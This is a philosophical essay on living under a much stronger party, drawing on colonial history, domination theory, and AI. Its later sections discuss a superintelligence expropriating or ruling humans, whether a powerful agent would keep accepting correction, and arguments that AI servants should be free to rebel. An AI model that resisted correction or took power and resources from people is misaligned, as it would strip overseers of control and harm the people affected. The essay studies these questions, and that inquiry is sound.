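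Suppose this fleet passes the island at night and never returns. Republicans seem committed to saying that the captain dominated the islanders for a few hours while they slept. But nobody would call this colonialism, and the accounts in this section don't imply that it is. The captain hasn't imposed an association on the islanders, they have no foreign regime to affirm or reject, and their decisions are entirely their own.

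Suppose the fleet anchors in the harbour and stays. The captain never asks for anything, but the islanders can see the guns, and before passing a law they start to wonder whether he would like it. Republicans worry about this kind of power. Renzo, however, would probably not call it colonialism even if the captain made open threats. He argues that a country that gives in to a threat is still making its own decision, like a clerk who opens the safe because a robber has threatened her children. Ypi is more willing to call unequal relations between independent countries neocolonial, but she is thinking of countries that trade and negotiate on unfair terms. She says less about a stronger country that makes no demands.

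Finally, suppose the captain comes ashore and declares himself governor. He may cancel any law the islanders pass, and they have no right to object if he does. He then returns to his ship and never cancels anything. Ypi can say that he has imposed unequal terms on them. Renzo's view is harder to apply. On his definition, a coloniser controls a community's decisions and the community has no right against that control. The governor has clearly taken away the right, but every law still comes from the islanders alone, so it is debatable whether a veto he never uses gives him control.

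The governor's announcement seems to matter a great deal, even though it doesn't make him any stronger. The islanders already had a dangerous neighbour, but now they make their own laws only because he allows them to. In the republican example of the colony that revolts against an empire's benign neglect, the empire is like the governor, not like the passing fleet, because it claims the right to rule. Our sympathy for the rebels may therefore be a response to this claim and not to the empire's strength.

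The history of colonialism gives only limited support to the idea that it is bad to live alongside a much stronger party. If Ypi or Renzo is right, a stronger party that takes over a people's government without their agreement wrongs them, even if it governs well. But neither shows that it wrongs anyone by being stronger, or by trading with people, advising them or leaving them alone. Their arguments are also about one political community ruling another. Someone who seized power over their fellow citizens would be a tyrant, not a coloniser, and the citizens' complaint would rest on each person's right to take part in government. A party that came to rule the whole world would be harder to classify. It would not displace a single self-governing people, because humanity has never governed itself as one, but it would take decisions away from the citizens of nearly two hundred countries.

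## Does unequal power or the ruler's character lead to mistreatment?

People who live under a much stronger party usually have a simpler worry than the loss of self-rule: that the stronger party will treat them badly. To judge how likely that is, we need to know what has made strong parties cruel in the past. If power itself caused most of the mistreatment, we should try to keep power spread out. If most of it came from cruel or fanatical people getting power, putting better people in charge might be enough.

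### Conquest without hatred

The Mongols killed enormous numbers of people in the thirteenth century, but they don't seem to have thought their enemies were evil. They wanted an empire, and they fought so effectively that few states could stop them. The Europeans who colonised the Americas, Australia and Africa also had a huge material advantage, and would probably have won whatever they believed. People who blame mistreatment on unequal power count these conquests among the worst atrocities in history, and point out that curing fanaticism might prevent atrocities like Hitler's but not conquests like Genghis Khan's.

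Genghis Khan may not be the best example of a ruler driven to conquest by religion. Some historians think he came to believe that the supreme god Tengri had given him a right to rule the world, so that anyone who resisted was defying heaven. But the early Mongol Empire was religiously tolerant, which suggests that he wasn't fighting to change what people believed. His religion may just have justified conquests he already wanted to make.

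A single ruler who had much more power over some subjects than over others would be a useful test case. In *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one…*, cousin_it suggests Leopold II, who was king of the Belgians and owned the Congo Free State as his personal colony. Leopold was good to the Belgians and horrible to the Congolese, and cousin_it concludes that abuse depends mostly on the size of the power difference.

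### Leopold in Belgium and in the Congo

Leopold got the Congo in 1885 after convincing other European governments that his aims were philanthropic and included ending the slave trade. *Concessions, Violence, and Indirect Rule* (Lowes and Montero, 2021) describes how he declared in 1891 and 1892 that the land and its raw materials belonged to his state. He then gave private companies the sole right to collect rubber in large areas, just as the new pneumatic tyre was making rubber valuable. He was the majority shareholder in two of these companies, Abir and Anversoise.

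Each man in the companies' territory had to deliver about four kilograms of dried rubber every two weeks. Around Baringa this took about ten days out of every fourteen, so fields went untended and people starved. If a man brought too little, the companies' sentries might whip him, hold his family hostage or kill him. Soldiers had to turn in a human hand for every bullet they used, to prove they weren't wasting ammunition. Lowes and Montero cite an estimate that 10 million people, about half the population, died between 1880 and 1920. Nobody had counted the population beforehand, and other estimates are far lower, but even the low ones exceed a million.

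Leopold had to deal with a parliament and a constitution in Belgium but not in the Congo, so the comparison fits cousin_it's explanation. It also fits explanations based on his motives. Many Europeans of the time thought Africans were inferior, and Leopold may have cared less about the Congolese than about Belgians. He also had more to gain from mistreating the Congolese. In *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, Herd attributes the abuses to the rubber trade and argues that greed, ignorance and incompetence have caused most of the suffering under dictators.

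The comparison shows that a ruler's good behaviour towards people who can restrain him is poor evidence of how he will treat people who can't. The governments that gave Leopold the Congo could have learned almost nothing about how he would rule it from his record in Belgium.

### The case for blaming the ruler's values

People who worry mainly about fanatical or malevolent rulers compare Leopold with other colonial rulers instead. William Bentinck, who governed India for the British in the 1830s, banned sati, the burning of widows on their husbands' funeral pyres, and introduced other humane reforms. British rule in India was still exploitative, but Bentinck's administration had nothing like Leopold's rubber quotas. If both men had great power over their subjects and only Leopold ran a regime of terror, the rulers' characters seem to explain the difference.

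But Bentinck and Leopold didn't have the same kind of power. Bentinck answered to the East India Company's directors and to Parliament, and either could dismiss him, while Leopold owned the Congo and nobody could remove him. The British record also looks much worse outside Bentinck's reforms. Tens of millions of Indians died in famines under British rule, and British settlers in Australia destroyed or displaced most of the people who already lived there. Indigenous people are now a small minority in Australia, whereas the Congo's population is still overwhelmingly Congolese.

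In the debate with Herd, cousin_it says that India's famines stopped as soon as the country became independent. That is slightly too strong, because Bihar had severe food shortages in 1966 and 1967, but India has had nothing like the Bengal famine of 1943 since independence. This is fairly good evidence that it matters whether rulers answer to the people who might starve. It isn't conclusive, because farming and transport also improved, and the new rulers may have cared more about Indians as well as having more reason to fear them.

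People who attribute mistreatment to the ruler's values rather than to unequal power also cite the period from about 1990 to 2015, when the United States was further ahead of its rivals than any country had been in modern times and there were unusually few wars between states. War is more likely when several countries have similar strength, because each may think it can win. When one country is far stronger, the others tend to give in or lose quickly. On this view, a great imbalance produces peace if the stronger party has liberal democratic values and genocide if it has a fanatical ideology.

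This is a good objection to the idea that any imbalance leads to violence, but a weaker answer to people who fear being at the mercy of a much stronger party. The United States could not do as it liked with the rest of the world, because Russia still had thousands of nuclear weapons and American presidents had to win elections. The period also included the Rwandan genocide of 1994, in which the government and its militias killed hundreds of thousands of mostly unarmed people. Ideology drove the killers, but their victims' helplessness made it possible to kill so many so fast.

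Most of the disputed cases required both unequal power and a motive to do harm. A fanatic with no power can't kill many people, and a powerful party with no reason to hurt anyone usually won't. It makes little sense to ask which was the real cause, just as it makes little sense to ask whether the match or the petrol caused a fire. Those who blame fanaticism accept that other causes contributed. They estimate that curing it might have prevented or reduced eight of the ten worst atrocities of recent history, which could be true even if preventing extreme imbalances would have stopped the same eight.

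Asking which cause we can control, unequal power or the ruler's character, is more useful. Values are hard to judge from outside, and people with terrible plans often think they are doing good. One commenter on *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that confident worldviews presented as rational and benevolent have also accompanied large-scale violence. Mill's defence of despotism over "barbarians" is an example. Power is easier to see than motives, though taking it from someone who already has it may start the war we wanted to avoid.

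### What the colonial studies can show

Historical comparisons like these involve only a few rulers, whose circumstances differed in many ways. Economists have tried to address this problem by finding cases where chance determined how a colonial power ruled a place.

Lowes and Montero compare people on either side of the Abir and Anversoise concession borders. When the companies got their concessions in 1892, Europeans knew little about the interior, so the contracts defined the territory by river basins. Villages just inside a border were therefore probably much like those just outside it. Lowes and Montero find no clear differences in rainfall, terrain, disease or, where records exist, earlier societies. Their comparison uses health surveys from 2007 and 2014 and covers people who lived within 100 kilometres of the border.

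People just inside the old concessions had about 1.4 fewer years of schooling than people just outside, in a region where the average was about five. They were also about 26 per cent less wealthy, and women and children ranked about nine percentage points lower in height for their age. The true gap in schooling could plausibly be anywhere from a few months to more than two and a half years. But any gap is striking, because the concessions lasted only fourteen years and had ended a century earlier.

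Leopold ruled both sides of the border, so neither his character nor general European prejudice can explain the difference between them. Inside the border, companies had a monopoly, their own militias and the backing of the state's army, and they paid their European agents more when the agents brought in more rubber. Outside it, traders lacked these powers. The study's result therefore supports the view that putting people under a party with unchecked power and a strong motive to exploit them does lasting harm. It can't separate the effect of the power from that of the motive, since the companies had both.

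Lowes and Montero also interviewed 520 people in Gemena, a town near the border, about the villages their families came from. Chiefs in villages inside the old concessions were 35 percentage points less likely to be elected, and did less to maintain roads and schools. The companies had killed or replaced chiefs who wouldn't enforce the quotas, and some of the replacements may have founded ruling families. Company rule thus seems to have left villagers with less control over their chiefs. People from these villages were also more trusting and more willing to share, perhaps because they had learned to rely on one another instead of on their chiefs.

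Lakshmi Iyer's *Direct versus Indirect Colonial Rule in India* (2010) compares areas that the British governed themselves with areas they left to Indian princes. The British tended to take over the better farmland, so a simple comparison would be misleading. But between 1848 and 1856, Lord Dalhousie, the governor-general, annexed states whose rulers died without a natural heir, and whether a ruler did so was largely a matter of luck. Iyer uses these deaths to estimate the effect of direct British rule, and finds that it left areas with fewer schools, health centres and roads after independence.

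The princes were hardly democratic, so their better record doesn't necessarily show that people do better under rulers of their own. One possible explanation is that the British could depose a prince who governed badly, whereas a British official usually moved to another post after a few years. If so, the princes governed better partly because a stronger power was watching them. That would support checks on rulers, though here the check was a colonial power that Indians could not vote out.

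James Feyrer and Bruce Sacerdote seem to find the opposite in *Colonialism and Modern Income* (2009), a study of 81 islands. They use the fact that prevailing winds affected when sailing ships reached an island, and so how long it was a colony. An extra century of colonial rule went with roughly 40 per cent higher income per person today. Time under American, British, French or Dutch rule was also more beneficial than time under Spanish or Portuguese rule, which is some evidence that who rules matters.

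Every island in the study had been a colony at some point, so the study compares longer with shorter colonial rule and can't show how either compares with staying independent. It also measures the income of current residents. On many Caribbean islands, most of the original inhabitants died after Europeans arrived, and the colonisers brought in enslaved Africans to work the land. An island can therefore have a high average income today even if its colonisers treated the original inhabitants monstrously.

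These studies are better evidence for the lasting effects of how a colonial power organises its rule than for either side's theory of why rulers become cruel. None of them measures how rulers treated people at the time or compares a kind ruler with a cruel one who had the same power.

### Giving people power at random

Powerful people may behave badly because greedy people seek power, not because power changes anyone. Historical evidence can't rule this out, but researchers can in laboratory experiments by choosing at random who gets power.

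In *Leader Corruption Depends on Power and Testosterone* (2015), Samuel Bendahan and colleagues had leaders decide how much money they and their followers would receive. Some options gave the leader more but left the group as a whole with less. In the first study, of 478 people, leaders took these options more often when they had more followers and when they had more options to choose from. In the second, of 240 people, leaders who had scored as more honest behaved better at first, but their honesty didn't protect them from the effects of power as the game went on. Leaders with both high power and high testosterone were the most corrupt.

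The experiment is evidence that power can change behaviour, at least for small sums over a short time. It is less clear that power changes character. Leaders with more followers may also have had more to gain by cheating them, so the experiment may only show that ordinary people give in more often when the temptation is larger. This distinction makes little difference to the people being ruled, since they are mistreated in either case.

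Katherine DeCelles and colleagues found a larger role for character in *Does Power Corrupt or Enable?* (2012). They measured moral identity, which is how important being a moral person is to someone's self-image. In a laboratory study, some students wrote about a time when they had felt powerful and others about an ordinary day. Each could then take up to ten points from a shared pool. Taking more improved their own chance of winning a prize but might empty the pool for everyone. Students who had written about an ordinary day took about 6.5 points. Among those who had written about power, students with a weak moral identity took about 7.5 and those with a strong one took about 5.5.

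If this is right, power exaggerates people's existing character, good or bad, so it matters a great deal whom we give it to. But writing about a memory of power is very different from having power, and psychologists have often struggled to replicate the results of short writing exercises like this one. The researchers also couldn't assign moral identity at random, so something else about these students might explain the difference.

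The leaders in Bendahan's study had real power over real money, so that study is better evidence than the other. Neither study gave anyone power close to an absolute ruler's, and neither tests Herd's claim that completely secure power improves people.

### Good values have to last

Even if a strong party's values decide how it treats people, and its values are good, they could change. Nobody knows how to prove that an agent's values will never change, and an imbalance leaves the weaker party with no protection if they do. This is probably the best argument for worrying about an imbalance even when the stronger party is kind, because it doesn't depend on a cynical view of human nature.

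Small yearly risks add up, as they did for the kind master with a constant chance of turning cruel. If a kind party has a chance *p* of turning hostile each year, the chance that it stays kind for *n* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance that it turns hostile at some point in those years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A yearly risk of 1 per cent becomes about 63 per cent over a century. A yearly risk of 0.1 per cent becomes about 10 per cent over a century and 63 per cent over a thousand years. To keep the risk over a century below 1 per cent, the yearly risk would have to be no more than about one in ten thousand.

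The calculation is correct for a constant yearly risk, but real risks are rarely constant. A king might be very unlikely to change in any given year of his reign and then leave the throne to a vicious son. Most of the risk would then come at the succession, and an average yearly figure would not show this. The risk could also fall over time, perhaps because the stronger party becomes more settled in its habits. If it starts at 1 per cent and halves every year, the total stays below 2 per cent.

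A constant rate also confuses uncertainty about whether the party can change with uncertainty about when it will. We might put the risk at 1 per cent a year because we think it is equally likely that the party will never change and that it has a 2 per cent chance of changing each year. The risk over a century is then about 43 per cent, not 63. Fifty years of good behaviour would also lower the chance that the party is the changeable kind from a half to about 27 per cent. That is reassuring only if a party that had turned hostile would show it, and a clever one might go on behaving well until it was sure of winning.

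Values can also change for the better. European states eventually abolished slavery and gave up most of their colonies, and reformers who sincerely thought these things were wrong deserve some of the credit. People who blame unequal power for mistreatment tend to think that colonies were no longer worth keeping, and point to how brutally France fought to keep Algeria. Suppose a kind party has a 1 per cent chance of turning hostile each year, and a hostile one has a 10 per cent chance of turning kind again. In the long run, it would be hostile about 9 per cent of the time. How reassuring that is depends on how much damage it could do while hostile, and the Congo's rubber companies did great harm in only fourteen years.

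Dividing power doesn't remove drift. If ten separate parties each have a 1 per cent chance of turning hostile every year, at least one almost certainly will within a century. Ten parties are safer than one only if the other nine can stop the hostile one. That is plausible for countries with similar armies, but much less so if one party could do terrible harm before the rest reacted. So the drift argument supports dividing power only where defence is reasonably easy, and nobody has measured the rates of drift it depends on.

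### Can the weaker party keep control?

We might avoid drift by keeping some influence over the stronger party and correcting it whenever it starts to change. People who blame the imbalance reply that if you can influence a powerful party against its will, you have power over it. Making sure that a strong party stays kind is therefore the same problem as making sure that it doesn't have all the power.

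This is partly right. If the islanders could make the governor go home whenever they chose, he wouldn't have uncontrolled power over them. But that doesn't mean they would need to be nearly as strong as he is. Bob has the key tonight, but Andrea still controls what he does with it. Elected governments control armies that could easily overthrow them, partly because an officer who attempted a coup couldn't count on the other officers to join in. *Sense-making about extreme power concentration* similarly notes that power is already very unequal and that people often abuse it, but within limits. One view in that discussion is that the greatest danger comes from undermining the checks and balances we have inherited.

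These checks work because the strong party consists of many people, or depends on people who might refuse to cooperate. A single agent that could act alone, like Kramer's giant, would have no officers to disobey it. People could control it only through leverage that it couldn't remove, and that leverage would be harder to find as the agent became more capable.

Alternatively, a party could have overwhelming strength and still want to accept correction, stopping when told to. The neat reply doesn't cover this case, because it is about influencing a party that resists. The willingness to accept correction might drift as well, but it could help a lot while it lasted. Suppose the party's kindness has a 1 per cent chance of failing each year, its willingness to accept correction has a separate 0.1 per cent chance, and people always notice and correct failures of kindness while they still can.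 The chance that the party ends up hostile and beyond correction within a century is then less than 4 per cent, compared with 63 per cent without correction.

Most of that improvement comes from assuming that the two failures are independent, which is doubtful. A party that no longer cared about people would have an obvious reason to stop listening to them. If whatever destroys its kindness also destroys its willingness to be corrected, the figure returns to 63 per cent. This kind of influence also differs from the islanders' power to send the governor home. By Pettit's standard, a willingness to accept correction is only another form of self-restraint, so it would make people safer without making them free. That could reasonably be enough for someone who is worried only about mistreatment.

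### Would it pay to prey on the weak?

Even a party that cares nothing for the people in its power might have selfish reasons not to ruin them. *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) develops this idea for a superintelligence that puts no weight on human welfare and only wants resources, such as zinc that people own.

If people can punish the superintelligence for theft, and doing so harms them less than putting up with the theft, it will buy their zinc. If it is too strong to punish but people can move to a rival superintelligence's territory, it will take some of their zinc, but not so much that they leave. In Thompson's third case, which is closer to the ones in this debate, one superintelligence rules everyone, and people can neither punish it nor leave.

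It can then either take everything at once or take a share each year, as a government does with taxes. Let *S* be what it gets in the first year by taking everything, and *s* what it gets in each later year, when people have little reason to produce more than they must. Let *T* be what it gets each year from taxing them. Let *δ*, a number between 0 and 1, measure its patience, so that a unit of zinc next year is worth *δ* units now. Over all years, taxing is worth *T*/(1 − *δ*) and taking everything is worth *S* + *δs*/(1 − *δ*). Taxing is at least as good whenever *δ*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

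Suppose that taking everything yields 100 tonnes in the first year and 5 in each later year, while taxing yields 20 every year. The superintelligence will tax people if *δ*, the value it places on a tonne next year relative to a tonne this year, is above about 0.84. If *δ* is 0.95, taxing is worth 400 tonnes and taking everything is worth 195. If it is 0.8, taxing is worth 100 tonnes and taking everything is worth 120. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it could make backups of itself and wouldn't have to die. The economist Mancur Olson used the same reasoning to explain why a settled autocrat takes less of what people have than a passing bandit does.

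In the bleakest case, the superintelligence has only one chance to take anything. Thompson argues that people could then produce just enough to live on, leaving nothing worth stealing. A patient enough superintelligence would pay them in advance to produce more. The idea comes from Peter Leeson's work on how people traded with bandits in west central Africa before colonial rule. Thompson concludes that total predation requires an impatient superintelligence that people can neither punish nor escape.

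Thompson's model is a useful correction to the idea that a strong party without good values must destroy everyone weaker. It also suggests that both sides of the historical argument have paid too little attention to what rulers need from their subjects. But the standard of treatment it predicts is very low. Thompson accepts that the superintelligence might become a "rational slave-owner", giving people food, healthcare and education only as far as this made them more productive.

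This reasoning can fail even among human rulers, as it did in the Congo. Abir's contract was for thirty years and Anversoise's for fifty, so their owners should have wanted to keep the rubber vines and the workers alive. Instead, they had nearly exhausted the rubber by 1905. Rubber plantations elsewhere were about to bring prices down, which gave the owners a reason to take as much as they could while rubber was still valuable, and their agents in the Congo earned more by collecting more right away. A ruler with a long future can still act impatiently if what he wants is about to lose its value, or if the people working for him won't be there to see the results.

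The companies also overcame the threat to stop producing by taking hostages to force people to collect rubber. Thompson points out that nobody can steal zinc that doesn't exist yet, but nobody could steal uncollected rubber either. Withholding work gives people bargaining power only if the stronger party can't force them to work.

The model's most important assumption is that human work is worth having. Thompson defends it by comparative advantage, the principle that a party better at everything can still gain by leaving some tasks to others. A superintelligence might leave zinc production to people, for example, because it had more valuable work to do. But people also use land, energy and materials, and if a superintelligence could get more from those by using them itself, it would have no selfish reason to leave them with people. As cousin_it points out, the early United States wanted Native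 Americans' land and didn't need their labour. Thompson suggests that people could pay a self-sufficient superintelligence to limit the harm it did them. They would need to have something it wanted, which would become less likely as its abilities moved further beyond theirs.

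## Does it matter if the subjects are content?

Suppose the foreign governor, who can cancel any law the islanders pass, has never mistreated anyone, and a survey finds that nearly all the islanders are happy for him to stay. Anyone who objects on their behalf is then complaining about something they don't mind. According to *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025), slave owners in the American South defended themselves in this way, arguing that some slaves were happy, so there was no reason to free them.

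Slaveholders had poor evidence that their slaves were content, because it was dangerous for slaves to say otherwise. In his 1845 autobiography, Frederick Douglass describes Colonel Lloyd, a Maryland planter who owned so many people that some of them didn't know him by sight. Lloyd met one of them on the road and asked whether the colonel treated him well. The man said no. A few weeks later he was in chains and on his way to Georgia with a slave trader, as punishment for finding fault with his master. Douglass thought this was partly why slaves, when asked, nearly always said they were contented and their masters were kind.

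An anonymous survey would avoid this problem if the islanders believed it was anonymous. Some would probably still say they were happy, and mean it.

### Contentment that fits the circumstances

In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they were sour anyway. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable, the social theorist Jon Elster used the term adaptive preferences for wishes that shrink, without the person noticing, to fit what is available. This differs from deliberately training yourself to want less, as the Stoics did, and also from learning. Someone whose job takes her from the city to the country may come to prefer the country because she now knows what it is like. A rough test is to make the old option available again. If she has learned something, she will still prefer the country when she could move back, but if she has only adapted, the city will start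 to look attractive again. We could learn more from the islanders' answers if the governor had first offered to leave and they had believed him.

The economist Amartya Sen argued that satisfaction is a bad measure of how well people's lives are going, because people adapt to their circumstances. He cited a health survey from near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers described themselves as ill or in indifferent health, but only 2.5 per cent of the widows did. Widows were among the worst-treated people in Bengal, so it is hard to believe they were healthier, and they had probably learned to expect very little.

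Sen could say this because a doctor can check the widows' health without asking them, by weighing them and taking their temperatures. No similar check exists for the islanders or a kindly master's contented slaves, who we are assuming are healthy, educated and safe. To show that their contentment hides a loss, we would already need to know that control over one's life is good for people who don't want it. So adaptation is a strong reason to distrust subjects' contentment in the real world, where subordination nearly always brings other losses, but a much weaker one when lack of control is the only possible loss.

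Adapting one's preferences to one's circumstances isn't always worrying. A forty-year-old who no longer wants to be a professional footballer has adjusted his wishes to what is possible, and few would see a problem with that. In *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, Enoch (2020) tries to identify the worrying cases by what caused the preference. Enoch thinks people's lives go better when they live by their own deep commitments, and that this is largely why consent matters. On this view, a preference caused by injustice is less fully the person's own. Suppose a woman has never wanted to study because her country's universities don't admit women. Because injustice caused her lack of interest, it is weaker evidence that she is living as she should, and it gives other people less reason to leave things as they are.

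This seems right about the woman, but we can't use it to decide whether the islanders have a complaint until we know whether the governor's power over them is unjust. If it is, their liking for him is suspect, but otherwise they may be like the footballer.

Explaining away what people say they want, as colonial officials often did, is also dangerous. If the islanders' contentment is poor evidence, that is a reason to give them more options and ask again, but it doesn't give anyone else the right to decide for them.

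Laborde (2024), in *Being Free, Feeling Free*, considers the reverse case of people who feel unfree, such as members of racial and sexual minorities who live in fear of rogue police officers or harassers. She asks whether believing that they are unfree makes them so, and answers with a qualified yes that depends on what it is reasonable to believe about the risk. If reasonable fear can make people less free, reasonable confidence should presumably make them freer. On that reasoning, a slave whose master is certain never to interfere would be freer than one who merely trusts an ordinary master.

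### Choosing a master

People can also agree to be in somebody's power. Suppose a man sells himself into slavery for life, knowing exactly what he is doing, and gives the money to his daughter. In *On Liberty*, Mill argued that the law should not enforce such a contract, because the principle of freedom "cannot require that he should be free not to be free". We normally let people make their own choices because we care about their liberty and because their choices are good evidence of what suits them. But a man who sells himself into slavery gives up all his later choices.

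In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick wrote that he believed a free system would allow people to sell themselves into slavery. Someone who agrees with him can argue that respecting people includes respecting their decision to depend on someone else. We let people do many things they can't undo, such as donating a kidney or having a child. If a nun takes a lifelong vow of obedience after years of thought, it seems disrespectful to tell her that the vow is worthless.

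Mill can accept most of this, because refusing to enforce a contract doesn't stop anyone from keeping it. The nun may obey her abbess until she dies, but the police won't bring her back if she leaves. The kidney donor can't undo his choice, but nobody gets to direct his life afterwards. Mill objects to forcing a man of sixty to keep a bargain he made at thirty, because the old choice has become poor evidence of what suits him. That is a good reason not to enforce the contract, but it matters only if the man changes his mind. If he stays glad of the bargain, Mill's argument doesn't show that he is badly off.

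Enoch thinks Mill also relied too heavily on consent in the case of Mormon polygamy. Mill condemned the practice but opposed using force to stop it, because the women had entered it voluntarily. Enoch objects that Mill never asked what had shaped their wishes. Mill did insist that the community let dissatisfied members leave, so the women were in a better position than the slave. But a right to leave helps a woman less if everyone she has ever known has taught her that she has nowhere to go.

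Consent is also less reassuring when no one can restrain the stronger party. A court can refuse to return a runaway to an ordinary master. If the islanders agreed to be ruled by someone no court could defy, they would have to trust him to release them when they asked. He might deserve that trust, but they would again depend on his goodwill, and so would their children, who had not agreed to anything.

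### Being raised by someone stronger

The philosopher Anca Gheaus argues in *Child-rearing With Minimal Domination* (2021) that even a happy child in a loving home can have a complaint about her parents' power. Suppose Maya's affectionate parents dismiss the nanny she has known since birth, move to a remote farm and teach her themselves, and Maya is cheerful about all of it. On Gheaus's account, her parents still dominate her, because they can keep her away from other adults who care about her without having to show that this is good for her.

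Pettit's usual test is whether people control the power over them, which small children can't do. Gheaus therefore asks whether children's own interests justify the power. These include an interest in becoming autonomous and in making the choices they are already mature enough to make. By this standard, many parents have too much power. They can refuse a vaccine that would benefit their child, or end her friendship with a neighbour. They also get these powers just by having a child, even if someone else would raise her better.

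Gheaus doesn't want to remove all of this power. A father will sometimes choose Saturday's outing partly to suit himself, and officials who checked every such decision would ruin the closeness that children need. So she aims for the least domination compatible with adequate care. She suggests compulsory early day care and a secular form of godparenting, which would give all children lasting relationships with adults whom their parents couldn't send away. Maya would then have somebody else to turn to if things went badly at home.

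People who care only about welfare could support these reforms as a protection against abuse. They would disagree with Gheaus if a reform made children slightly worse off overall, because she thinks republicans should sacrifice some of children's other interests to reduce domination. She raises a difficult case in the comments under her short Justice Everywhere post, *Having slaves and raising children*. A ten-year-old would enjoy playing for more than four hours a day, but the extra play would do nothing for her development and would slightly delay her independence. Gheaus doubts that we should cut children's play to make them autonomous sooner, and leaves the case open. Most parents would probably let the child play, which suggests that her enjoyment can outweigh a little more time in their power.

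In the same post, Gheaus compares parents with slaveholders because the law gives both more control over other people than they can justify. But a slaveholder can free his slaves, whereas a parent who handed her child over to the state would usually make things worse for the child. Julia Hermann, a commenter, adds that people were wrong to think slaves lacked their owners' abilities, while young children do lack some of the abilities of adults. Children also grow out of their dependence, and good parents help them do so, whereas the islanders don't need a governor to bring them up.

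A ruler could be far wiser than ordinary adults without making them comparable to children. We let adults run their own lives because they understand their choices well enough, and they would still understand them if someone far wiser came along. If the standard were being wiser than anyone else available, the arrival of a far cleverer party would turn everyone into children. The comparison is more convincing if the world becomes too complicated for adults to manage, as a mortgage is for a six-year-old. Even then, Gheaus's standard would allow the ruler only as much power as the adults' interests required. Adults could also decide for themselves whether the benefits of a relationship are worth some domination, which Gheaus thinks young children can't do.

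### Servants who want to serve

Humans may one day hold power over AI systems that are perfectly content. *Against Willing Servitude* (Bales 2024) considers future AI systems that have moral status, meaning that they matter for their own sake, and that want nothing except to serve people. Bales assumes that they are about as intelligent as humans, enjoy their work, never have to do anything immoral and could leave whenever they liked. They have also never wanted anything else, so nobody has brainwashed them out of earlier desires. The makers of these systems could guarantee that they don't mind their position, whereas we can only stipulate this about the kindly master's slaves.

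Bales thinks designing them this way would still impair their autonomy. A servant like this vacuums because someone wants a clean floor and cooks because someone wants dinner, so all its wishes depend on somebody else's. He compares it to the philosopher Thomas Hill's example of a wife who buys the clothes her husband prefers and invites the guests he wants to see. Bales thinks she and the AI servant both lack self-respect, because they don't respond properly to their own value. The AI servant is the more extreme case, since even a very servile person has some wishes of her own.

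Bales also objects to how the servants got their desires. In an example from Alfred Mele, a dean hypnotises Beth, a relaxed graduate student, into being just like Ann, a hard-working one. Afterwards they have the same ambitions, but only Ann's seem to be her own. Bales argues that an outside influence on someone's desires is illegitimate if it disrespects them as an agent, and that building a mind as a tool for our own wishes disrespects it in this way.

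It is hard, though, to say what the servants lose. Beth had other plans before the dean changed her, but the AI never did. If its makers hadn't built it to serve, they would have built a different mind or none at all, so being built to serve didn't deprive it of a better life. Bales replies that its makers could still have wronged it. If a husband changes his wife's restaurant order to something healthier while she is away from the table, he may wrong her even if the meal does her no harm. Bales also borrows a case from Gregory Kavka, in which a couple have a child only in order to sell it into slavery. This seems clearly wrong even if the child's life is better than not existing.

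These examples are good evidence that the makers could do something wrong, but weaker evidence that the servants would be badly off. The wife had ordered something else, and the enslaved child will probably grow up wanting to be free. To match Bales's servants, the couple would have to engineer their child to love slavery. Many people would find that even worse, but it is hard to tell whether they would pity the child or condemn the couple. Suppose lightning scrambled a factory's computers and happened to produce a mind exactly like one of these servants. Nobody would have disrespected it by giving it its desires. Bales could still say that its lack of self-respect is a flaw in its life, but someone who cares only about welfare will ask why the flaw matters if the mind is happy.

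In *Against Designing "Safe" and "Aligned" AI Persons (Even If They're Happy)*, Schwitzgebel (2025) argues that self-respect is good in itself. He asks us to imagine a servile mind, then give it a proper sense of its own worth while changing as little else as possible. He thinks this change makes the world better, but admits that the argument has no force for anyone who doesn't share his intuition. He also expects that a classical utilitarian would approve of a world full of delighted AI slaves. One of his examples is a talking cow in a Douglas Adams novel that wants to be eaten, recommends parts of its body to diners, and then goes off to shoot itself. The cow's enthusiasm seems to make the scene more disturbing, though someone who cares only about welfare can also object, because the cow loses the rest of a possibly happy life.

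Steve Petersen, who defends creating AI servants, compares them to people who are content to wash dishes for a living. Schwitzgebel answers, drawing on earlier work with Mara Garza, that human dishwashers had a childhood in which they could explore other values and reject the ones their parents preferred. He thinks AI systems with the moral standing of humans should have something similar before they commit to a life of service. The choice to serve would then be more convincingly their own, but nobody could guarantee that they would make it, and Schwitzgebel accepts that they would have to be free to rebel.

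Pruss (2026) goes further, arguing that it is wrong to make a digital person for any purpose, even so that it can live its own free life. This seems too strict, because parents who have a second child partly as a companion for the first don't obviously wrong the second. Bales, by contrast, suspects that a creator could choose a being's goals without impairing its autonomy, if the creator did so for the being's own good and left it plenty of freedom to decide how to pursue them.

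### Paying to decide for yourself

Economists have tried to measure how much people value control for its own sake. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) paired participants in Switzerland. One member of each pair, the principal, could keep the right to run a risky project or give it to the other, the agent. Whoever ran the project chose between two versions, one better for the principal and the other better for the agent. They also chose and paid for a level of effort from 0 to 100, which was the percentage chance that the project would succeed.

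The principal stated how much effort she would make herself, and the least effort she would accept from the agent to give up control. At that minimum, she should have been indifferent between keeping control and handing it over. Later, without telling her, the researchers turned these two choices into ordinary lotteries and asked what guaranteed sum she would accept instead of each.

Suppose the principal would make an effort of 50, which costs her 25 points and gives her an even chance of success. She gets 220 points if she succeeds and 100 if she fails, so keeping control leaves her with either 195 or 75 after the cost of effort. The least effort she would accept from the agent is 40. Handing over control then gives her a 40 per cent chance of 190 points and a 60 per cent chance of 100, and she spends nothing on effort. If she would swap the lottery from keeping control for a certain 110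 points, and the one from handing it over for a certain 130, she must have been willing to give up 20 points to stay in control.

The average gap among the Swiss participants was 27 points. Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020), in *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, repeated the experiment in France and Japan and analysed the choices of 274 principals. The principals treated the lotteries with and without control as equally good when control was at stake, but valued those without control 13 to 25 per cent more when it was not. About nine in ten principals showed some preference for control.

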